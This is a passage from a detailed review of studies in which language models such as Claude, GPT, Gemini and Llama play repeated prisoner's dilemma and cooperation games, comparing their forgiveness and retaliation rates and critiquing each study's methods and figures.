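*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in matches of 100 rounds, with 100 matches for each type of opponent. Each opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 1 across opponents.

Each model was scored on several traits. A player was *nice* if it was not the first to defect, and *retaliatory* to the extent that it defected immediately after an unprovoked defection. *Forgiving* meant cooperating again after a defection, and a player lost marks if it kept defecting once its opponent had resumed cooperating. This definition of *forgiving* is close to Axelrod's.

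All three models usually waited for the opponent to defect first, but they differed in how they responded after that. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40 per cent of the time, but became much more cooperative once the opponent's rate passed 60 or 70 per cent. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually, cooperating in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with hostile opponents and never quite reaching full cooperation with friendly ones. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with opponents that never defected, but cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time with any that did.

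Fontana and colleagues also estimated which standard strategy best matched each model's moves. Llama 3 was closest to grim trigger throughout. Grim trigger would produce the same sudden jump in cooperation, because even an opponent that defects one time in ten sets it off after about ten rounds on average, leaving about 90 rounds of defection. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 resembled grim trigger against hostile opponents and the always-cooperate strategy against friendly ones.

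No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at the same time against any opponent, whereas tit-for-tat is all three. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave friendly opponents but seldom punished them, while Llama 3 punished but rarely forgave.

But a random opponent is a poor test of whether forgiveness works, because it doesn't cooperate to make amends and its later moves don't depend on what the model does. Defecting earns more in every round, so a player who recognised the opponent as random would always defect. By that standard, Llama 3 played best of the three, although its low forgiveness score makes it look like a bad partner.

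The amount of history in the prompt also affected the results. In a preliminary test against a program that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defecting after about five to ten rounds. It kept defecting if the prompt listed only the last ten rounds, but if the prompt listed the whole match, it drifted back towards cooperation and always cooperated after round 50. In a table of probabilities, this drift would have looked like a willingness to break deadlocks. Fontana and colleagues attribute it to a bias towards cooperation and difficulty with long prompts, and they used the ten-round version in the main experiment.

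### Seven evolutionary tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros report the largest set of matches in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran seven tournaments between language models and classical strategies, using the standard payoffs. The models made 31,949 decisions and wrote a short explanation before each one. The models could see the stopping probability and the earlier moves of the match, and were prompted to maximise their total score.

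Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classical strategies, one Google model and one OpenAI model. The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The seventh had 20 players: four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a "Bayesian" program. This program estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next.

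| Tournament | Stopping probability | Google model, first to last phase | OpenAI model, first to last phase | Most common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Older models** | 10% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 | Win-stay lose-shift, 6 |
| **Older models** | 25% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 | Tit-for-tat, 3 |
| **Newer models** | 10% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 | Bayesian, 7 |
| **Newer models** | 25% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 | No change at all |
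| **Newer models** | 75% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16 |
| **Newer models, random player put back each phase** | 10% | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2 | Bayesian and generous tit-for-tat, 4 each |
| **Three models** | 10% | 4 to 6 | 4 to 3 | Bayesian and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6 each |

Claude 3 Haiku went from four copies to five in the last tournament.

Payne and Alloui-Cros take the models' survival as a sign that they were competitive, but their rule for updating the population made survival fairly easy. They multiplied a strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded to a whole number. Apart from small corrections to keep the total at 24, a strategy with two copies therefore kept two unless it scored more than about 12 per cent above the average or 13 per cent below it. This is probably one reason nothing changed in the 25 per cent tournament with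 the newer models.

The 75 per cent tournament was the exception. Matches lasted an average of 1.3 rounds, too short for any threat of retaliation to make cooperation worthwhile. Gemini cooperated in only 2 per cent of its moves, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 per cent and had died out by the third phase.

For the newer models, Payne and Alloui-Cros also report how often each one cooperated after each outcome of the previous round.

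| Cooperation rate, % | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited (p_CD) | After exploiting (p_DC) | After mutual defection (p_DD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini, 10% stopping** | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| **GPT-4o mini, 25%** | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| **GPT-4o mini, 75%** | 100 | 16.7 | no cases | no cases |
| **GPT-4o mini, 10%, random player put back** | 99.3 | 23.4 | 45.1 | 11.6 |
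| **GPT-4o mini, three models** | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10%** | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25%** | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75%** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10%, random player put back** | 99.1 | 11.0 | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, three models** | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku, three models** | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |

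Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, made amends most often and was the most likely to break a deadlock. Gemini almost always retaliated after being exploited and rarely made the first move back to cooperation. GPT-4o mini retaliated less often than Gemini, but still about four times out of five in most tournaments. Its high overall cooperation rate came from sustaining mutual cooperation, and it was nearly as unlikely as Gemini to leave mutual defection.

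If the rates from the three-model tournament applied independently in every round, two Claude 3 Haiku players would need about 3 rounds to recover from one exploitation, two GPT-4o mini players about 12, and two Gemini players about 49. With a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each round, a match lasts ten rounds on average, so most matches between Gemini players would end before they recovered.

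Claude 3 Haiku's leniency also made it exploitable. An opponent that defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points immediately. At the same stopping probability, it would lose only about 1.5 points on average to Claude 3 Haiku's retaliation, compared with about 3.6 to GPT-4o mini's and 10 to Gemini's. Most of this difference comes from p_DC, because a player that is slow to return to cooperation punishes a single defection for several rounds.

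When the stopping probability rose from 10 to 25 per cent, Gemini became less forgiving and GPT-4o mini became more forgiving. Gemini's change makes more sense, since a shorter match leaves less time to benefit from restored cooperation. GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rate of 16.7 per cent at a stopping probability of 75 per cent means very little, because the model forgave once in only six cases.

GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rate was also three times as high in the three-model tournament as in the ordinary one with the same stopping probability. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret similar shifts in Gemini's rates as adaptation to its surroundings. But a different mix of opponents could produce such a shift even if a model never changed its strategy. For example, a model that forgives an opponent's first defection but not its fifth will have a high average p_CD against opponents that rarely defect and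 a low one against those that exploit it repeatedly.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance could account for the smaller differences. Their description of the results also does not always match their tables. For example, they write that the older OpenAI model lost copies at a stopping probability of 25 per cent, but the table shows two copies in every phase. All five models were small or old even in 2025, so the results may be weak evidence about larger models from the same companies.

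### When the opponent changes strategy

A model might also have to decide whether to keep trusting an opponent whose behaviour has changed. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports matches between models and 240 classical strategies. The matches either lasted exactly 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. In a separate experiment, the opponent switched strategies partway through the match.

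Singh and colleagues define forgivingness as the share of an opponent's defections that a player answers with cooperation, which is the pooled forgiveness rate. They define retaliation as defecting right after the opponent defects. The two rates should therefore add to 100 per cent for any player whose opponents have defected.

The paper concludes that the models were nice, ready to retaliate and generous, and did as well as the best classical strategies. The evidence for this is weak, because the paper never names the models and its table of forgiveness scores lists only classical strategies. Some of those scores also look wrong. For example, "always cooperate" has a forgiveness score of zero, although by definition it forgives every defection. That score would make sense only if no opponent had ever defected against it.

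When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20 per cent and then slowly recovered. Singh and colleagues describe this as a response to betrayal. But returning to cooperation would lose points against an opponent that had permanently switched to defecting.

They also compared the best model with ten people. The model took an average of 3.7 rounds to adjust to a switch, compared with 5.4 for the people. But elsewhere they write that models adapt more slowly than people. They also state that people cooperated more after the switch, but their table gives 62 per cent for people and 67 per cent for the model. Another row lists 81 per cent cooperation with an average payoff of 4.25. If that means points per round, it is impossible under the standard payoffs, because a player that cooperates this often can average at most about 3.4. The experiment would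 need repeating with named models before anyone could rely on it.

### Whether the stated reasons explain the moves

A model may retaliate to deter further defections, because it expects the opponent to defect again, or because it has misread the history. The move is the same in each case. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to tell such reasons apart by studying the explanations the models wrote before each move. For a random tenth of these, they had two language models, Claude 3 Haiku and a version of Gemini Flash, record whether each explanation mentioned how long the match might last and whether it included a view of the opponent's strategy.

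Gemini mentioned the length of the match in about 95 per cent of its explanations, and OpenAI's models did so in about 76 per cent of theirs. The gap was widest at a stopping probability of 75 per cent, where Gemini mentioned the length in 146 of 148 explanations and cooperated in only one of those cases. OpenAI's model mentioned it in 3 of 10 and cooperated every time.

After a defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76 per cent of the time if their explanation included a view of the opponent, and never if it didn't. Gemini retaliated 97 per cent of the time with such a view and 85 per cent without one. Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as strong evidence that the reasoning produces the move. They argue that the explanation constrains the choice because the model writes it first.

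Fontana and colleagues are wary of asking models to justify their choices because the justification comes after the choice and may itself contain made-up claims. An explanation written before the move partly avoids this problem. Even so, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. "Never" covers only about 23 explanations. An explanation that justifies retaliation will also usually mention the opponent's defection, and one of the two coders, Claude 3 Haiku, counted any response to the opponent's past moves as a view of the opponent. The coding would therefore link retaliation to views of the opponent even if the explanation had no influence on the move.

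Mistakes in a model's reasoning are better evidence of whether that reasoning guides its moves. In the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini once calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure was 1.3. It then argued for building cooperation and cooperated, which it almost never did otherwise. In another match, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had always cooperated, although its opponent had just defected, and it cooperated too. In both cases, the move fits the mistaken explanation better than the actual situation. Some apparent forgiveness is therefore a failure to notice the defection.

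However, these are a few selected cases, and a move doesn't always follow from the explanation. In one match, GPT-4o mini wrote that the game had a 75 per cent chance of ending, then that it would cooperate to build trust. A more convincing test would be to keep the history the same, change one step in the written reasoning, and see whether the move changes. Payne and Alloui-Cros didn't do this.

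The explanations are still useful for seeing which considerations a model leaves out. After eight rounds of mutual defection, Gemini recognised that the opponent might be locked into the pattern. It then defected again after comparing only the next round's payoffs, without considering what restored cooperation would be worth later. Claude 3 Haiku did consider later rounds in a match against the random player. It had just been exploited, but it cooperated in the hope of a longer cooperative relationship, which a random opponent can't provide.

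### Strategies written in advance

If a model writes its complete strategy before the match, researchers can inspect the rule that will determine its moves. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write such strategies. Each was to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, with 25 of each kind for every model and prompt style. GPT-4o then turned the strategies into code, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs.

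The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly opened with cooperation and then played roughly like tit-for-tat. The aggressive ones usually opened with a defection. Some of Claude's aggressive strategies also had a rule to break deadlocks by trying cooperation after several consecutive rounds of mutual defection. Willis and colleagues suggest that such rules help explain why Claude's aggressive strategies cooperated 21 per cent of the time with each other, compared with 15 per cent with the cooperative strategies.

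In some matches, the researchers reversed each player's move with a probability of 10 per cent to test how well the cooperative strategies recover from accidental breakdowns in cooperation. The prompt styles were a plain description of the game, the same description followed by a round of self-criticism, and a real-world story with the same structure, such as a trade negotiation.

| Average points a round when cooperative strategies met each other | No mistakes | 10% mistakes |
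|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, plain description** | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| **GPT-4o, self-criticism** | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| **GPT-4o, story** | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain description** | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism** | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story** | 2.64 | 2.51 |

At this rate of mistakes, two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25 points, and two generous tit-for-tat players with q = 1/3 would average about 2.74. The comparison with the table is loose because each figure there averages over many different strategies, but GPT-4o's strategies clearly recovered better than plain tit-for-tat, while Claude's did worse unless the prompt told a story. This may be partly because Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals. A program that falls behind by accident and defects until it catches up would turn a single mistake into a long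 conflict.

Willis and colleagues also let the three attitudes compete in populations of twelve, where more successful players gradually replaced the others. They ran each version 100 times, starting with equal numbers of each attitude. With Claude's self-criticised strategies, the aggressive attitude took over in 16 per cent of runs without mistakes and 37 per cent of runs with them. The researchers suggest that mistakes help aggressive players because an opponent can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate.

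## Differences between model families and generations

Most of these studies tested only a few models, and each study used its own prompts and opponents, so it is hard to tell whether one company's models are generally more forgiving than another's. The largest comparison under a single set of rules is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which Felipe Affonso posted in April 2026. He had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games.

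Ten of the games were about cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games in which players choose how much to pay into a shared pot, and three about sharing a resource, a restaurant bill or a crowded bar. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated this length in advance and listed every earlier round. Randomly chosen letters stood for the moves, so a bias toward one letter should average out.

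Sixteen of the models, most of them small, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with five matches for each pairing. The nine larger models played only the fixed programs, once per program in each game. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore played 72 cooperation matches, while Gemini 3 Flash played 549.

### Telling tit-for-tat from grim trigger

Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected. The rate after a defection is the pooled forgiveness rate, which includes all such rounds regardless of the model's own last move.

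| Cooperation rate, % | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8 | 4.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6 | 0.3 | Grudge-holder |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5 | 2.8 | Grudge-holder |
| **GPT-4.1** | 72.2 | 1.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1 | 1.0 | Unconditional defector |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3 | 22.2 | Anti-reciprocator |

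Affonso calls a model a strict reciprocator if it cooperates more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation and less than 10 per cent after defection, and he compares it to tit-for-tat. If the rate after defection is below 3 per cent, he calls the model a grudge-holder and compares it to grim trigger. By that rule GPT-4.1 should be a grudge-holder, but he lists it as a strict reciprocator.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro also fall on opposite sides of the 3 per cent line, but the difference between them could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections (4.5 per cent) and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181 (2.8 per cent).

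A bigger problem is that this rate can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger. Both defect whenever the opponent has just defected, so both score zero. They differ only after a past defector has gone back to cooperating, when tit-for-tat cooperates and grim trigger keeps defecting. Any sign of a grudge in the published averages would therefore be in the rate of cooperation after the opponent cooperates.

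Calculating how the two strategies would score against Affonso's thirteen prisoner's dilemma programs gives a rough idea of what to expect. The figures below are not from his paper, and they assume that a program opens with cooperation unless he states otherwise.

| Cooperation after the other cooperated, % | Plays the strategy throughout | Always defects in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 100 | 89 |
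| **Grim trigger** | 81 | 72 |

Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in round ten and scored 92.8 per cent, more than grim trigger could reach against these programs, so it probably resumed cooperating with some past defectors. GPT-4.1 almost always defected in round ten and scored 72.2 per cent, which is what a grim trigger player would score if it did the same. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round ten and scored 77.5 per cent, which is between the scores of the two strategies. So GPT-4.1 may hold grudges more consistently than the Gemini model that Affonso calls a grudge-holder.

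This comparison is only suggestive, because Affonso's percentages also include the six cooperation games that aren't prisoner's dilemmas, and a model can defect after cooperation for reasons other than a grudge. The comparison doesn't work for Gemini 3 Flash, which also played other language models.

One of Affonso's programs, suspicious tit-for-tat, allows a direct test of whether a model is playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The program defects in round one and then copies the model's previous move. If the model cooperates in round one and retaliates in round two, the program cooperates in round two because it is copying the model's first move. In round three, a tit-for-tat player then cooperates, while a grim trigger player defects. Affonso reports only the averages, but he states that the choices from every round are publicly available, so anyone could check round three. Each of the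 larger models played this program at most once in each of the four prisoner's dilemmas, so a convincing answer would need more matches or other programs that defect and then return to cooperation, such as the random one.

The same data could give separate estimates of p_CD and p_DD, the probabilities that a model cooperates right after being exploited and right after mutual defection. The pooled rate would not distinguish a model that sometimes cooperates after mutual defection but never after being exploited from one that does the reverse.

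### Whether a little forgiveness prevents deadlock

Affonso argues that forgiveness rates of 4 to 9 per cent, which most of the Claude models had, prevent a single defection from locking the players into mutual defection. This seems too optimistic for a ten-round match. A player who forgives 4.5 per cent of the time, independently in each round, has about a 34 per cent chance of forgiving at least once in nine rounds. At 8.8 per cent, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance is about 56 per cent.

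Forgiving once may not restore cooperation either, because the opponent has to cooperate in return. Two generous tit-for-tat players who let 4.5 per cent of defections pass would take about 22 rounds on average to recover from one exploitation and about 33 to recover from mutual defection, both much longer than the match. If Claude Opus 4.6 recovers from breakdowns within ten rounds, it must be mainly because it cooperates when an opponent does.

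### A model that cooperated more after defection

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso points out that an opponent could exploit this by defecting, and that the pattern matches no known strategy in game theory.

It also contradicts Pal and colleagues' results for the same model. In their baseline, Llama almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation and after exploiting the other player. Affonso's figure of 14.3 per cent combines these two situations.

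Llama may be biased toward the letter L, which always meant cooperation in Pal and colleagues' prompts, and this could explain part of the difference. Affonso randomised the letters, so such a bias could not have raised Llama's cooperation in the same way.

But his randomisation may have caused a new problem. In an example in his supplement, the letter for cooperation changes between rounds of the same match. If that happened in the actual matches, a model that lost track of the letters might well seem to respond to cooperation with defection.

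The mix of games could also affect Llama's pattern. In the bar game, for example, going out is worthwhile only if most other people stay at home, so it can make sense to do the opposite of what the others just did. Researchers would need to see the pattern in the prisoner's dilemma alone before treating it as a disposition.

### The last round

When players know that a game lasts ten rounds, they can defect in round ten without being punished. Here is how often the larger models cooperated in the last two rounds, across all cooperation games and opponents.

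| Cooperation rate, % | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 54.1 | 0 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 30.4 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated with an opponent that had just defected, so its 57 per cent cooperation rate in round ten means that it cooperated with most of the opponents that were still cooperating.

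Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, while the Gemini 3 models build a reputation to exploit it at the end, but he acknowledges that the Claude models may simply not be applying backward induction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit his description well, since its cooperation rate nearly halved in the last round.

The models' behavior in one-shot games is another reason to doubt that they value cooperation for its own sake. A model that did would presumably cooperate in those games too, but Claude Sonnet 4 always defected when Pal and colleagues described one. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark of cooperation between language models, also reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Tit-for-tat would more simply explain why Claude cooperated in the last round. A player who copies the opponent's previous move, regardless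 of how many rounds remain, cooperates in round ten with anyone who cooperated in round nine.

Gemini's last-round behavior may have changed between versions. In Pal and colleagues' matches of known length, Gemini 2.5 Pro always cooperated in the last round, whereas Gemini 3 Pro never did in Affonso's games. However, the prompts and opponents also differed between the two sets of games.

### Changes from one generation to the next

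Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across OpenAI's generations and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across Google's. But the OpenAI figures compare GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller size class. The table lists models of different sizes separately.

| Models, oldest first | Cooperation overall, % | Cooperation after the other defected, % |
|---|---|---|
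| **GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini** | 50.3 → 38.5 → 6.3 | 18.3 → 5.6 → 2.8 |
| **GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano** | 15.1 → 1.5 | 5.9 → 1.0 |
| **GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4** | 53.7 → 23.0 → 48.4 | 1.5 → 1.8 → 4.8 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash** | 8.3 → 28.5 → 56.8 | 6.1 → 11.1 → 0.3 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro** | 56.2 → 35.7 | 2.8 → 0.4 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6** | 69.0 → 70.9 | 8.8 → 4.1 |
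| **Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6** | 70.4 → 71.5 | 4.1 → 4.5 |

Across generations, OpenAI's small models (Mini) became about eight times less cooperative, while Google's (Flash) became nearly seven times more cooperative. The companies' larger models did not follow these trends. Cooperation fell and then largely recovered between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and it dropped from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Within a generation, larger models tend to cooperate more. The full-size GPT-4.1 cooperated in more than half of its rounds, compared with 38.5 per cent for the Mini version and about 15 per cent for the Nano version, though the full-size model faced different opponents. An undated forum post, *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, also reports that smaller models in a series defect more, based on about 10,000 games between more than 100 models. Comparing a Mini model with a later Nano model therefore makes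 the decline in cooperation between generations look steeper than it was.

GPT-4o Mini defected in about half of its rounds and GPT-5 Mini in about 94 per cent, which is slightly less than twice as often. Affonso is therefore wrong to warn that a business switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often.

Gemini 3 Flash was by far the most cooperative of the three Flash models but also the least forgiving. It cooperated after only about 6 of its opponents' 1,875 defections, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash did so after about 356 of 3,206. Nearly all of the rise in cooperation among Google's models came from reciprocating cooperation more often. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 12.5 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, compared with 83.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. In OpenAI's Mini models, the rate of cooperation fell both after an opponent cooperated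 and after it defected.

Among Anthropic's models, Affonso finds that the small Haiku models cooperated just under 40 per cent of the time and the larger Sonnet and Opus models around 70 per cent. He reads this as a sign that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But only the Haiku models played against other language models, some of which almost always defected.

After the first round, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 68 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 37 per cent. Their opponents could account for more than half of this gap, since Opus's opponents cooperated in about 72 per cent of rounds and Haiku's in about 50 per cent. If Opus had faced as many defections as Haiku and responded to each move at its usual rate, it would have cooperated about 49 per cent of the time after the first round. However, Haiku may have provoked some of its opponents' defections.

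According to *CoopEval*, recent work suggests that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Affonso's data show no such pattern for models he tested both with and without extended reasoning. Overall cooperation barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8 per cent without and 39.3 with) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5 and 26.5). DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than its V3 model (36.6 per cent against 31.0) and was much more likely to cooperate after a defection (22.8 per cent against 8.8).

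### Comparing the studies

The table below brings together the main results on forgiveness, with "narrow" standing for p_CD.

| Model | Study | Method | Sense of forgiveness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | Akata and colleagues, 2023 | Ten rounds against a program that defects once | Axelrod's | Never cooperated again |
| **Llama 2, GPT-3.5** | Fontana and colleagues, 2024 | 100 rounds against random opponents | Close to Axelrod's | Forgave friendly opponents |
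| **Llama 3** | Fontana and colleagues, 2024 | 100 rounds against random opponents | Close to Axelrod's | Rarely forgave |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025 | Tournament with a random end | Narrow | 62.6% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025 | Tournaments with a random end | Narrow | 15.5 to 47.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025 | Tournaments with a random end | Narrow | 0 to 11.0% |
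| **Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5** | Pal and colleagues, January 2026 | Separate questions about one round | Narrow | 0% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | Pal and colleagues, January 2026 | Separate questions about one round | Narrow | 26% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | Affonso, April 2026 | Ten-round matches | Pooled | 22.2% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | Affonso, April 2026 | Ten-round matches | Pooled | 18.3% |
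| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | Affonso, April 2026 | Ten-round matches | Pooled | 11.1% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Affonso, April 2026 | Ten-round matches | Pooled | 4.5% |
| **GPT-4.1** | Affonso, April 2026 | Ten-round matches | Pooled | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | Affonso, April 2026 | Ten-round matches | Pooled | 1.0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | Affonso, April 2026 | Ten-round matches | Pooled | 0.3% |

The studies agree most closely on GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Affonso tested both models in matches, as did Payne and Alloui-Cros. GPT-4o Mini was more forgiving in both studies, and Affonso's pooled rates fall within the range of the p_CD and p_DD rates from Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. This agreement is encouraging because one study used matches of known length and the other used matches that ended at random.

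Llama 3.3 70B's rates of 26 and 22.2 per cent are also close, but probably by coincidence. Llama also left mutual defection 56 per cent of the time in Pal and colleagues' baseline, so pooling its answers there would give a rate between 26 and 56 per cent, depending on how often each situation came up.

Results for one model in a family don't carry over well to the others. When told that a match would last ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for nine of them in Pal and colleagues' matches, while GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still repeats older findings that GPT-4 is particularly unforgiving and that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are especially forgiving toward opponents that seldom defect. It summarizes those studies from 2023 and 2024 accurately, but they provide very little evidence about the current models from OpenAI and Meta.

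### Why Claude looks forgiving in some studies and not in others

The Claude models have the most confusing record of any family. Claude 3 Haiku forgave most exploitations. Claude Sonnet 4 never forgave one, even though it played like the Forgiver strategy in Pal and colleagues' baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated after cooperation but rarely after a defection of any kind.

Some of these differences depend on how forgiveness is defined. Claude 3 Haiku was forgiving in the narrow sense, while Claude Opus 4.6 was probably forgiving in Axelrod's sense, since it seems to have resumed cooperating when its opponents did. Sonnet 4 always tries to end a deadlock and GPT-4o never does, yet the two look equally unforgiving if judged only by p_CD.

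But definitions can't explain the whole difference. A Forgiver player would have a pooled forgiveness rate of about 38 per cent against Affonso's thirteen prisoner's dilemma programs, mostly because it keeps cooperating after mutual defection. None of the six Claude models he tested was above 9 per cent.

One possible reason is that Anthropic's models changed after Sonnet 4. Another is that Pal and colleagues' baseline prompt included only one earlier round, while Affonso's prompts included all of them. Claude Sonnet 4's answers changed even when the prompt included two. Two other differences may also matter. Affonso told the models when the match would end, which makes restoring cooperation less valuable in the later rounds, and let them write out their reasoning, while Pal and colleagues allowed only a single letter. Neither study ran the same Claude model under both procedures, which would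 be needed to separate these explanations.

The amount of history may well matter most, though no published result confirms this.

### Newer models

No study published since June 2026 seems to report forgiveness rates for the newest models in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. Recent papers sometimes test older models. For example, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, from November 2026, mainly uses a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 2025. Three other studies provide some indirect evidence.

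Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how models treat a teammate who has made a mistake. Four agents have to escape from a room by giving a four-part password, and each knows only one part. An agent can pay a coin to check a part that a teammate has solved, and Chen treated fewer checks as a sign of more trust. An agent who gives a wrong password dies, and if nobody tries, one agent dies at random. Three of the agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that made it reliable or unreliable.

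| Checks per game | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always reliable | Teammate failed once, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

After a single early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as often as it would with no history with the team, even though the teammate was reliable in the next ten games. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 regained some trust. Chen writes that checking stayed well above the level for a reliable teammate, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more often than it would have without the failure.

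The models also differed in which teammates they checked after a failure. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated on the teammate who had failed, whereas the two Claude models checked the whole team. When a teammate failed twice in a row, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at that teammate, compared with 24 per cent when the two failures were far apart.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's caution is consistent with its very low forgiveness rate in Affonso's games. But the teammate in Chen's game gains nothing by being wrong, so the models there were forgiving incompetence rather than betrayal. Chen's game also had only ten runs for each pattern of failure and five with a reliable teammate.

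Of the three studies, *From Apology to Action* covers the most recent systems: GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Like Pal and colleagues, the researchers specified the outcome of the previous round. Two copies of the same model could then apologise, and in one experiment also compensate each other, before choosing their next moves. When one player had exploited the other, two copies of GPT-5.5 or of Gemini 3.1 Pro both cooperated after an apology with compensation, so the victim cooperated right after being exploited. Mutual cooperation did not follow such apologies between copies of Claude Opus 4.8 or of Mistral Large 3.

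This is the reverse of what Claude's and Gemini's earlier records would suggest. However, the victim had already received an apology and a payment, so this isn't p_CD as usually measured. In Pal and colleagues' baseline, where nobody could apologise, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never cooperated right after being exploited. The change could therefore come from the compensation, the newer models or both.

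*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The abstract reports marked differences between model families in forgiveness and exploitation in repeated games, but it doesn't name the models or give any rates. The paper also used each model's choices in five to ten situations to predict its behaviour in new ones, and on average the predictions accounted for about half of the variation. A short test like this could show a user roughly how a new version differs from the last, but it would be a poor guide to how a model will respond to a particular defection, because about half of the variation remains unexplained.

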